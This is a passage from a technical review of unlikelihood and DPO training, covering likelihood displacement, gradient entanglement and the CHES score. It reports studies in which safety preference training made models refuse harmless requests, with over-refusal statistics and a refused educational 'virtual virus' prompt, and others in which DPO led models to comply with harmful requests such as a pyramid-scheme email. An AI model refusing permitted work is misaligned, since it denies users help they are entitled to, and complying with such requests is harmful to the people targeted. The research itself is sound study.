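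He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used plain gradient ascent on dialogue models a few months before the unlikelihood loss appeared. They wrote a list of 500 malicious replies, such as "you are stupid", and searched for inputs that would make the model give each reply a high probability. When the search succeeded, they lowered the reply's log-probability until it no longer passed a threshold. After each of these steps, they took an ordinary training step on real dialogue.

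On the Ubuntu dataset of technical-support chats, the search initially succeeded for 16.4% of the listed replies. After training, it succeeded for none of them, and its success rate on a separate list of similar replies fell from 12.6% to 2%. Perplexity rose from 59.5 to 60.4. On film subtitles, perplexity rose from 70.8 to 77.9, but in a run with twice as many malicious replies it fell to 68.8, so differences of this size may partly be noise.

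These figures come from a version that He and Glass had already corrected. The first version also lowered the probability of normal text's words when they were frequent in the malicious replies. He and Glass therefore stopped penalizing six common words, including "you", "i" and "are", and the marker that ends a reply. In "i hate you", for example, only "hate" received a negative update.

When He and Glass penalized overused replies such as "I don't know", they ran into a problem with the marker that ends each reply. Every negative example contained it, so the model learned not to stop and wrote long, ungrammatical replies. Removing the penalty on the marker entirely made replies extremely short, so they reduced the penalty to a tenth of its original size. On a dataset of telephone conversations, the most common reply then made up 12.4% of the output instead of 37.4%, and perplexity hardly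 changed. Human raters preferred the new replies in 36% of comparisons and the old ones in 18%, with no preference in the rest. Stricter limits on repeated replies increased variety but eventually brought back the ungrammatical output.

### Wrong languages and artificial sentences

A translation model trained only on pairs involving English can attempt other pairs, such as French to German, but it often answers in the wrong language. The model receives a tag that specifies the target language. In *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*, Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023) created negative examples by taking correct translations into English and replacing the English tag with another, such as the German one. They penalized the model for producing the English sentence under the German tag while continuing to train it to produce that sentence under the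 English tag.

On OPUS-100, a dataset with about 100 languages, the share of output in the wrong language fell from 93.7% to 14.6% for language pairs the model had not trained on. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, rose from 3.9 to 15.0 for these pairs. For pairs the model had trained on, BLEU went from 29.0 to 29.2, and it changed by 0.1 on each of two other datasets. The comparison model had received the same number of extra training steps, so these results are better evidence that the method does little harm than a comparison with a model without the extra steps would be.

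In a 10,000-step run on OPUS-100, BLEU on untrained language pairs began to decline after about 3,000 steps, although wrong-language output remained rare. Zan and colleagues suspect the model was overfitting to the negatives. They chose their final model from before the decline, using a measure of how well the network's internal representations separated the languages.

A small average decline in performance can also hide a decline on common cases. In *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*, Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020) used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, to generate negative examples that make sense only locally. They penalized these sentences with the same loss at several weights. Perplexity rose far less on real text than on the artificial sentences, except with a large weight on their smallest model.

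Wick and colleagues then tested whether the models matched verbs to their subjects. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the singular "cabinet" comes between the plural subject and its verb. In sentences with five such distracting nouns, the penalty cut the error rate of their largest model from 12.9% to 7.0%. With no distracting nouns, the error rate rose from 0.7% to 1.2%, because local word patterns had been reliable in these sentences. Such sentences made up about 95% of the test, so I estimate from the published counts that the overall error rate rose from about 0.8% to 1.2%.

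### A test on mathematical reasoning in 2026

There is less evidence from more recent models. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, used the token-level loss to prepare Qwen2.5-Math models for reinforcement learning. They trained the models on 50,000 correct solutions from a stronger model, then tested the effect of also penalizing 50,000 wrong solutions to which the original model had assigned high probability. The penalty was meant to shift probability from these mistakes to other approaches, so that the model would explore more during reinforcement learning.

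The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on the skill it was meant to improve. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Pass@1 fell from 26.2% to 25.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 38.8% to 37.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. When the models had many attempts at each problem, the share solved fell from 80.6% to 79.1% for the larger model but rose from 69.0% to 69.4% for the smaller one. Both still had higher Pass@1 than models trained with conventional SFT, which scored 20.2% and 35.7%.

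The side effects were therefore still small, but Mu and colleagues had kept the penalty's weight low because large gradients could destabilize training. The loss pushes less on a token as its probability falls, but this gives little protection here. A wrong solution to which the model assigns high probability consists mostly of high-probability tokens, and the loss pushes hardest on those, whether or not they contain the mistake.

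### Why the cost was small

The measured cost may be small because the penalty pushes less strongly against an output as that output becomes less likely. There are two other possible explanations: the researchers continued ordinary training alongside the penalty, and many of their negatives were outputs that the model already favoured. None of these experiments changed one of these three features while keeping the other two fixed, so they don't show how much each contributed.

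He and Glass's results show that side effects can be small without the fading factor. But they stopped lowering a reply's probability once it fell below the threshold, which also prevents large updates on unlikely text, and they exempted the words that had been harmed most. The fading factor is probably essential for the token-level loss on long passages, where the updates from hundreds of negatives would otherwise add up. Welleck and colleagues didn't test this by running the same training with plain gradient ascent.

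Penalizing words the model already favours can't fully explain the small harm either. Most of the earlier words that the token-level loss penalizes are unlikely at any given position, yet perplexity rose by only 5%. When Welleck and colleagues penalized 90% of the words in the model's own continuations, all the penalized words were ones the model favoured, but it still got worse.

The evidence for ordinary training is more direct. In preliminary experiments, He and Glass found that they needed it to preserve the model's original performance, and the damage to frequent words was worse when they gave it less weight. Wang and colleagues offer a way to measure its contribution separately, by estimating how far the positive and negative parts of an objective each move a model towards the answers it gives at the end of training. In DPO on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the positive part accounted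 for most of this movement on prompts like those in the training data. They did not apply the method to the unlikelihood loss.

The perplexity figures may also understate the side effects, because the models were tested on the kind of material they were still being trained on. Welleck and colleagues kept training on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia articles. He and Glass trained and tested on the same kinds of conversation, and Zan and colleagues checked the language pairs that they were still training on. Ordinary training was maintaining performance on this material, so skills outside it could have deteriorated more without affecting the scores.

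## Why preferred answers can fall together with rejected ones

The token-level unlikelihood loss has a separate term that raises the probability of the correct next token. DPO has no such term, because its loss depends on the preferred response only through the margin between it and the rejected one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that observed DPO driving the probabilities of both responses towards zero. For example, *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium during long training on 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH. Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average log-probability fell from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected responses and from −247.2 to −308.3 for the preferred ones. The gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6, so the margin improved.

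### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the model before training, $\pi_{\text{init}}$, with the model after training, $\pi_{\text{fin}}$. Displacement has occurred on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ if the preference loss has fallen and

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\log \pi_{\text{fin}}(y^+\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\log \pi_{\text{init}}(y^+\mid x)$$

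Displacement occurs when the average log-probability of the preferred responses is lower at the end of training than at the start. For a single pair, it occurs when the log-probability of that pair's preferred response falls over training.

Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, a refusal might lose probability to a differently worded refusal, which is harmless, or to instructions for forging a prescription. In mathematics, few of the possible answers are correct, so almost any displacement does harm. Razin and colleagues suggest that this may be why DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks in earlier studies.

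The DPO loss permits displacement because it depends only on the margin, which doesn't change when both log-probabilities fall by the same amount. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows the same thing in a simplified model where each response has a score and a normalizer makes the probabilities sum to one. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same normalizer, and it cancels out of the margin. The loss therefore doesn't prevent a joint fall, but it doesn't reward one either, so something else must lower the preferred response's probability.

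### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace this effect to the gradients of the two responses. The gradient of a log-probability lists, for each parameter, how fast the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Let $g^+$ be the gradient for the preferred response and $g^-$ the gradient for the dispreferred one. A DPO step on one pair changes the parameters by $C(g^+-g^-)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times a weight that starts at 1/2 and shrinks as the margin grows.

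For a small step, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters. (To compute an inner product, multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results.) This gives

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\approx C\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\approx C\left(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\right)$$

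In the first equation, the squared norm $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ is the effect of the positive update, which always raises the probability of the preferred response. The inner product is the side effect of the negative update. If raising the probabilities of the two responses requires similar changes to the parameters, the inner product is large, and lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The table shows three cases, with the changes in units of $C$.

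| Squared norm, preferred | Squared norm, dispreferred | Inner product | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

Suppose the squared gradient norms are 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the rejected one. If the inner product of the gradients is 5, both responses become less likely while the gap between them grows. If it is 3, the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The gap never shrinks, because its change is $C\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert^2$, which can't be negative.

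The inner product of the two gradients can't exceed the product of their lengths, which is 6 in all three cases. The preferred response's probability can therefore fall only if the dispreferred response has the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues often found that it does. One likely reason is that dispreferred responses often contain more unlikely tokens, which produce larger logit changes than likely ones. Another is that a longer response adds up the gradients of more tokens.

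If the preferred response has the longer gradient, both responses can become more likely, as in the last row. This matters for safety because the aim is usually to make the harmful answer rare, not just rarer than the refusal. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a refusal from −20 to −12 and that of a harmful answer from −25 to −21. The margin between them grows by 4, but the harmful answer becomes about 55 times as likely. In a run on a summarization dataset, Yuan and colleagues found that both log-probabilities tended to rise, especially towards the end.

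Other preference losses give the two gradients unequal weights, which changes the outcome. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the range of weight ratios that raises the preferred response and lowers the dispreferred one. For the first row of the table, the preferred gradient needs between 1.25 and 1.8 times the weight of the dispreferred gradient. Below 1.25 both responses fall, and above 1.8 both rise. DPO's ratio is always 1, so both responses fall. For the second row the range is 0.75 to 3, which includes DPO's ratio. The range narrows as the gradients become more alike.

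In models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses usually had a positive inner product. DPO on Pythia-2.8B often lowered the probabilities of both responses. CPO, a variant that adds an SFT term on the preferred response, sometimes raised both.

### How shared words pull a response down

Yuan and colleagues argue that words shared by the two responses cause much of the overlap. For example, if the preferred response is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the dispreferred one is "Negative sentiment based on my judgement", both updates apply to the same context at the first word, so "Positive" gains probability and "Negative" loses it. The word "sentiment" is then pushed up when it follows "Positive" and down when it follows "Negative".

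These two updates don't cancel, because a token's logit changes more when the token is less likely. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative". The positive update raises its logit by 0.1 and the negative update lowers it by 0.4, in units of the step size. If the network treats the two contexts as nearly the same, both updates apply in both contexts, for a net change of about −0.3. "Sentiment" then becomes less likely after "Positive", even though it belongs to the preferred response.

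The loss from each shared word can be small. If one other token has all the remaining probability, the log-probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" falls by about 0.06. "Positive" itself gains about 1 if the two opening words start out equally likely, so it would take 17 such shared words to outweigh that gain. The argument also depends on an assumption from Pal and colleagues (2024) that shared words are at least as likely in the preferred response as in the dispreferred one.

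To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred response became more likely when the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when it was "Positive sentiment", and its probability fell further with the longer version above. In a similar pair, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

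In the runs with shared words, however, the preferred response's probability fell even though the measured inner product stayed below the level at which the equations predict a fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The experiment supports the claim that shared words make the fall worse, but the equations did not correctly predict when it would begin.

More recent evidence also suggests that common words contribute to entanglement. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that removing frequent tokens made the gradients of preferred and dispreferred responses less similar at every checkpoint measured, though it does not present this as a general cure.

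Preferred and rejected responses don't always fall together, and when they do, the fall may not begin at once. In an experiment with a single pair, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step raised the probability of the preferred response and close paraphrases of it, lowered that of the rejected response, and hardly changed that of unrelated responses. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a run in which the preferred response's probability rose slowly before declining, while the rejected response's fell throughout. The gradients for both responses change as the model does, so the preferred response can become more likely at first and less likely later.

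### How "Yes" can gain when training prefers "No"

Entanglement can be used to predict whether the preferred response becomes less likely, but not which responses become more likely. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues address the second question by analysing the network's last layer. A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden embedding and the token's row of the output matrix, which they call its unembedding. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding towards the preferred token's unembedding $W_{+}$ and away from the dispreferred token's $W_{-}$. The logit of any other token $z$ therefore changes in proportion to $\langle W_z, W_{+}-W_{-}\rangle$.

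In an invented example, each word's unembedding has two coordinates. The first is negative for words of denial and positive for words of agreement, and the second measures how natural the word is as a one-word reply. The training pair has "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
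| No | (−4, 2) | +1 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Never | (−4, −2) | −1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (4, 4) | +2 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" is (0, 4), and the step shown moves the hidden embedding by one-eighth of it. Both words express denial, so the denial component cancels and the hidden embedding moves only towards words that are natural replies. "Yes" gains the most because it is the most natural reply of the three. Training also updates the unembeddings, which favours "No", but here that only brings its final probability to 0.43.

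The full result gives the rate at which the preferred token's log-probability changes during training with very small steps. With $p_+$, $p_-$ and $p_z$ as the current probabilities, it is proportional to

$$m-(1-p_{+}+p_{-})\,\langle W_{+},W_{-}\rangle-\sum_{z\neq +,-}p_z\,\langle W_z,\,W_{+}-W_{-}\rangle$$

The term $m$ is never negative and includes the effects that raise the preferred token's probability. The second term lowers that probability when the two unembeddings are similar. The third lowers it when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction of the difference, as that of "Yes" does in the example.

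Razin and colleagues measured how much of the difference $W_{+}-W_{-}$ points along the preferred token's own unembedding. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part along it had length 0.16 and the part at right angles to it had length 3.14. With so much of the difference at right angles, tokens with other meanings can gain a lot of probability. However, the part at right angles was also the larger of the two for "Yes" over "No", where the tokens that gained most were mainly other spellings of "Yes". Comparing the two lengths is therefore not enough to distinguish benign displacement from catastrophic displacement.

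### Training on a single prompt

The experiment behind this theory used prompts that ask a model whether it would make a given statement. Razin and colleagues first gave three models one epoch of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, with one-word answers. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred token. They repeated this with ten different prompts and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the runs.

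| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Fall in preferred | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None reported |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None reported |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None reported |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

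In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03. This was the largest fall, but it was harmless because almost all of the lost probability went to lowercase "yes", with or without a space in front. The worrying cases are those where the two trained tokens had similar meanings. In OLMo-1B, training "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" within five steps in all eight runs that the researchers kept, by an average of 0.40.

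That rise did not last. By step 25, a lower-case "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the top gainers. The table measures each fall from a high point to a later low point, and these falls were often temporary too. In four of the six cases, the preferred token was among the three biggest gainers between the start of DPO and step 100, so it ended more likely than it began. Only "No" over "Never" in OLMo-1B and "Yes" over "No" in Llama-3-8B could meet the formal definition of displacement at the end of training. The experiment shows that probability can move to an opposite answer even in a minimal setting, though in these runs the shift was mostly temporary.

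### The CHES score

In longer answers, each token of the dispreferred response can affect each token of the preferred one. The effect of one position on another is proportional to the inner product of their hidden embeddings, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions at both positions. A positive coefficient means that the negative update pushes the preferred token down. Razin and colleagues found that on average more than 69% of these coefficients were positive, across three models and two datasets. They simplified the theory by setting every coefficient to one, which leads to the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

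$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle \sum_{k}h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}},\;\sum_{k'}h_{x,\,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_{k}h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}}\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}}$ is the model's hidden embedding of the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the preferred response, just before it predicts token $k$. The first sum adds these embeddings over the whole preferred response, and the second does the same for the dispreferred response. Their inner product measures how similar the model's representations of the two responses are, and so how strongly the update against the dispreferred response also lowers the probability of the preferred one. The last term subtracts the preferred response's similarity to itself, which represents how much its own positive update raises its probability. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

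The score has the same form as the entanglement equation, but with the sign reversed and sums of hidden embeddings in place of the gradients. If the preferred response's summed embedding has a squared length of 4, an inner product of 5 with the rejected response's sum gives a score of +1, and an inner product of 3 gives −1.

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two datasets of paired answers. They scored every pair and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They then trained each model on each subset separately for one epoch of DPO and measured the change in the preferred responses' average log-probability. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement in every model. The preferred responses' log-probability fell sharply in the highest-scoring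 subsets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones.

Two other measures of similarity failed the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. The other was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. When the researchers chose subsets by either measure, the probability of the preferred responses rose in almost all of them and fell only slightly in the rest.

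The failure of edit distance seems to conflict with the sentiment experiment, where adding shared words made the fall worse. But the answer pairs in that experiment differed by a single word, which is rare in ordinary datasets. Answers with very different wording can also produce similar hidden embeddings.

Some of the score's success in this test may come from length instead of similarity. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings on UltraFeedback were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms and raises the score. High-scoring pairs often had longer dispreferred responses, and Razin and colleagues didn't test length as an alternative predictor. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version of the score when they filtered data for safety training.

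### Earlier explanations and the squeezing effect

The single-prompt experiment shows that several previously proposed causes of displacement are not necessary for it to occur. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) had attributed displacement to limited model capacity and the presence of many training examples, but it occurred in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on one example. A later paper by the developers of DPO had attributed it to the initial SFT. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment without SFT and still saw large falls. For example, when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.94 to 0.10.

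More examples can still make displacement worse. This is obvious when one prompt's preferred answer is another's dispreferred answer, but it can also happen when the pairs don't contradict each other. Suppose one pair prefers "No" to "Never" and another, on a different prompt, prefers "Sure" to "Maybe". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.20 and "Maybe" 0.05 on the first prompt, training on the second pair usually makes "No" less likely on the first prompt, because raising "Sure" lowers "No" by more than lowering "Maybe" raises it.

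The squeezing effect is harder to separate from the embedding account. The positive update offsets squeezing when the two responses share a context. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability therefore never falls when training uses one pair of single-token answers and the hidden embedding stays fixed. Yuan and colleagues reach the same result for a model that starts with equal probabilities on several tokens. Razin and colleagues conclude that an explanation must include how the hidden embeddings change during training.

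For longer answers, this conclusion goes too far. The terms that CHES summarizes come from updates to the output matrix, and those updates would occur even if every hidden embedding were frozen. Squeezing also reappears in the coefficients that CHES sets to one. Let $v$ be a token of the preferred response and $p$ the model's predictions at its position. Let $a$ be a token of the dispreferred response and $p'$ the predictions there. The coefficient is

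$$\alpha=\mathbb{1}[v=a]-p'_v-p_a+\sum_u p_u\,p'_u$$

where $\mathbb{1}[v=a]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. If the tokens differ and the predictions at the two positions are the same, $-\alpha$ is the expression $p_v+p_a-\sum_u p_u^2$, which determined who gains and who loses from a single negative update. With the probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01 at both positions, a preferred token of 0.20 and a dispreferred token of 0.01 give a coefficient of +0.33. The negative update raises the 0.70 token and so pushes the preferred token down. If the 0.70 token is the dispreferred one, the coefficient is −0.36 and the preferred token gains.

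The accounts therefore describe parts of the same process. Squeezing makes the coefficient positive when the model strongly favours the same token at both positions and neither trained token is that one. Shared words make it positive through the first term. The similarity of the hidden embeddings determines how strongly the push at one position affects another. CHES keeps the similarity and drops the coefficients, although almost a third of them were negative in some settings or close to it on average.

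The theory also treats the hidden embedding of every possible text as a separate parameter that training can move freely. In a real network, the same layers compute all of these embeddings, so a training step that moves one also moves others. The theory omits this effect and any other influence of the network's architecture. The gradients that Yuan and colleagues use cover all the parameters, so they include the effect of shared layers, but they require a backward pass for each response, while computing CHES takes only one forward pass over the data.

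Both theories describe the change at one moment, not over a whole training run. For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues could not characterize which responses become more likely, so a high CHES score predicts a large fall but not whether the fall will be harmful. They studied when such falls are harmful in safety training, where harmful answers are easier to tell from good ones.

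## Safety training on refusals, and its effect on other abilities

In safety training, displacement is harmful when it shifts probability from refusals to answers that comply with harmful requests. Razin and colleagues saw this in two chat models after ordinary DPO. Most other experiments with safety preference data have found the opposite problem, in which the model also refuses harmless requests.

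### How training on refusals made two models comply

Razin and colleagues used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developers had already given them some safety training. Each model wrote two answers to each of 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise a general reward model chose between them, although choosing at random gave similar results. Razin and colleagues then trained each model on its own answer pairs from 85% of the prompts, or about 370 pairs. One pass through these in batches of 32 takes only about a dozen updates.

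After training meant only to make the models refuse, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell similarly on the test prompts. Developers often accept a few more unsafe answers in exchange for a more helpful model, but this training did not aim to make the models more helpful.

The models already refused most of the prompts, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. In Llama's training pair, the preferred response was "I cannot write an email encouraging women to join a pyramid scheme", and the dispreferred response was a slightly reworded refusal. After DPO, Llama wrote the email. This resembles the single-token experiment in which training "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

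Razin and colleagues also trained the models only on pairs of refusals, and separately only on pairs of non-refusals, and the refusal rate dropped in both cases. The drop after training on pairs of refusals is stronger evidence of a side effect, because those pairs contain no compliant answer whose probability training could raise directly. With pairs of non-refusals, DPO's positive update favours a compliant answer, which could lower the refusal rate even without displacement.

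### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tested three ways to prevent the drop. The first added to the loss an SFT term for the preferred response. The second replaced the models' own answers with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each containing a refusal and a non-refusal written by other models and labelled by people. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which are the pairs whose two responses the model represents least similarly.

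The table shows the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability over each training set, along with what happened to the refusal rate.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

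Filtering worked better than the SFT term, even though Razin and colleagues had chosen that term's weight to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The preferred responses still became much less likely in the filtered runs. When Gemma was trained on the original pairs, the log-probability of these responses fell by 59.2 and the refusal rate fell too. With the filtered pairs, the log-probability fell by 45.7 but the refusal rate rose. A developer who looked only at the probability of the preferred responses would have seen a large drop in both runs and could not have told which model had become less safe.

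The likely reason is that filtering changed what the model learned to avoid. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, so the filter favoured pairs that train the model away from a compliant answer. The preferred refusals lost probability, but most of it may then have gone to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign. Razin and colleagues did not measure where the probability went.

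The filter also removed most of the training data, leaving about 18 pairs, fewer than one batch. Razin and colleagues did not compare these with 18 pairs chosen at random. A small dataset is not enough to prevent the problem, because pairs of two non-refusals made up less than 30% of the data, and training on them alone still lowered the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. The gold runs are harder to interpret because they differed from the original runs in three ways: the pairs always contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, other models had written the answers, and the learning rate was one-fifth as high.

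### When displacement is harmless

Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully to improve instruction following and benchmark scores, and conclude that displacement in this kind of training may often be benign and need no remedy. They do not claim that DPO usually makes models unsafe. A request for a workout plan has many good answers, so if the preferred answer becomes less likely, the model can give another that is just as useful. However, if a model improves after DPO, that shows only that the gains outweighed any harm from displacement.

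General preference training can also lower refusal rates. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO to two versions of a model that differed in the last stretch of their pretraining, using ordinary user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Across three sets of unsafe prompts, the two versions' refusal rates fell by an average of 9.1 and 6.8 percentage points from the SFT stage. People may simply have preferred answers that complied, in which case the model learned that preference from the data.

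No one appears to have directly replicated the SORRY-Bench result on newer or larger models. As late as September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) illustrated the danger with an example from the original experiment, in which Gemma-2B-IT refused to explain how terrorists could infiltrate a government agency before DPO but complied afterward.

Related experiments on newer models mostly found more refusals after DPO. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used 4,410 preference pairs to train small models to refuse requests that look harmless but misuse connected software tools. Most of the models, which included versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, refused more often after training, but their refusal rates remained low by the strictest measure. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses labeled safe or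 unsafe. DPO markedly lowered the probability that Gemma-2-9B assigned to the preferred responses, but the model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests in the HarmBench test fell from 42.0% to 6.7%.

These experiments show that a model can become much safer even as the preferred responses become much less probable. They do not contradict Razin and colleagues, because none of them used mostly pairs of the model's own refusals.

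### Refusing harmless requests

The gains in safety often come with over-refusal. Two common tests for it are XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, and the larger OR-Bench. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then with several preference losses. The table gives averages over the eight models, in percent.

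| Training | Unsafe answers (HarmBench) | Over-refusal (XSTest) | Over-refusal (OR-Bench) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 59.0 |
| DPO | 4.8 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 54.6 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 49.9 |
| IPO | 26.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 58.3 |
| Suan | 11.6 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 57.7 |

After DPO, the models gave unsafe answers about an eighth as often as before, but they refused about a quarter of the harmless XSTest prompts. When asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, the DPO version of Mistral refused and then repeated the refusal word for word.

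All four preference losses lower the probability of a dispreferred response, so a negative update does not always cause this much over-refusal. SafeDPO widens the margin further when only one of the two responses is safe. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one, which limited over-refusal but left the models much less safe. Suan, a new loss from Cherednichenko and Klypa, also restrains the probabilities of both responses and balanced safety and over-refusal better. Its advantage may be overstated, because they chose one of its settings partly by the XSTest score of one of the eight models and used default settings for the other losses.

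The comparison with SFT cannot show how much of the over-refusal came from negative updates, because the SFT models were trained only on general instructions, while the DPO models were also trained on thousands of preferred safe responses. Training on safe responses can cause over-refusal even without negative updates. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models trained by SFT to refuse harmful requests also refused the harmless parts of those requests, such as a plea for help or a description of an everyday event. Rephrasing these parts to look less like the training prompts reduced refusals.

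Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, also saw over-refusal after SFT. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 safe responses in Hausa, a West African language, its over-refusal rate rose from 9.6% to 40.5%. DPO then lowered the rate to 11.0%, but their fluency score for refusals (0 to 1) fell from 0.238 to 0.023.

The DPO model over-refused less than the SFT model and wrote less fluently, but this may not be a trade-off. Its helpfulness and fluency scores were both close to those of the original model, which scored 0.021 on fluency. DPO may have undone most of what SFT had taught, or a fault in the setup may have kept the SFT training from carrying over. Either explanation is consistent with the figures.

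Comparing a model with safety SFT before and after DPO comes closer to measuring what DPO adds. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model trained on safe answers with written reasoning refused 8.2% of harmless XSTest prompts before DPO and 19.3% after. When the preference pairs for DPO were chosen in a more standard way, the model reached a perfect safety score but refused 48.2% of the harmless prompts. DPO also gave the model further positive updates on safe answers, so the negative updates may not account for all of the increase in over-refusal.

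### Knowledge, reasoning and faithfulness to a task

In Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests, average accuracy on MMLU fell from 59.0% to 54.6% after DPO, while accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell only from 72.7% to 71.7%. MMLU accuracy fell by 5.3 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.8 in OLMo-3-7B, but rose by 0.3 in Qwen-3-8B. The largest drop was in DeepSeek-7B, from 31.2% to 19.7%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so this model may have stopped giving answers in the expected format, which could lower its score even if it had lost no knowledge.

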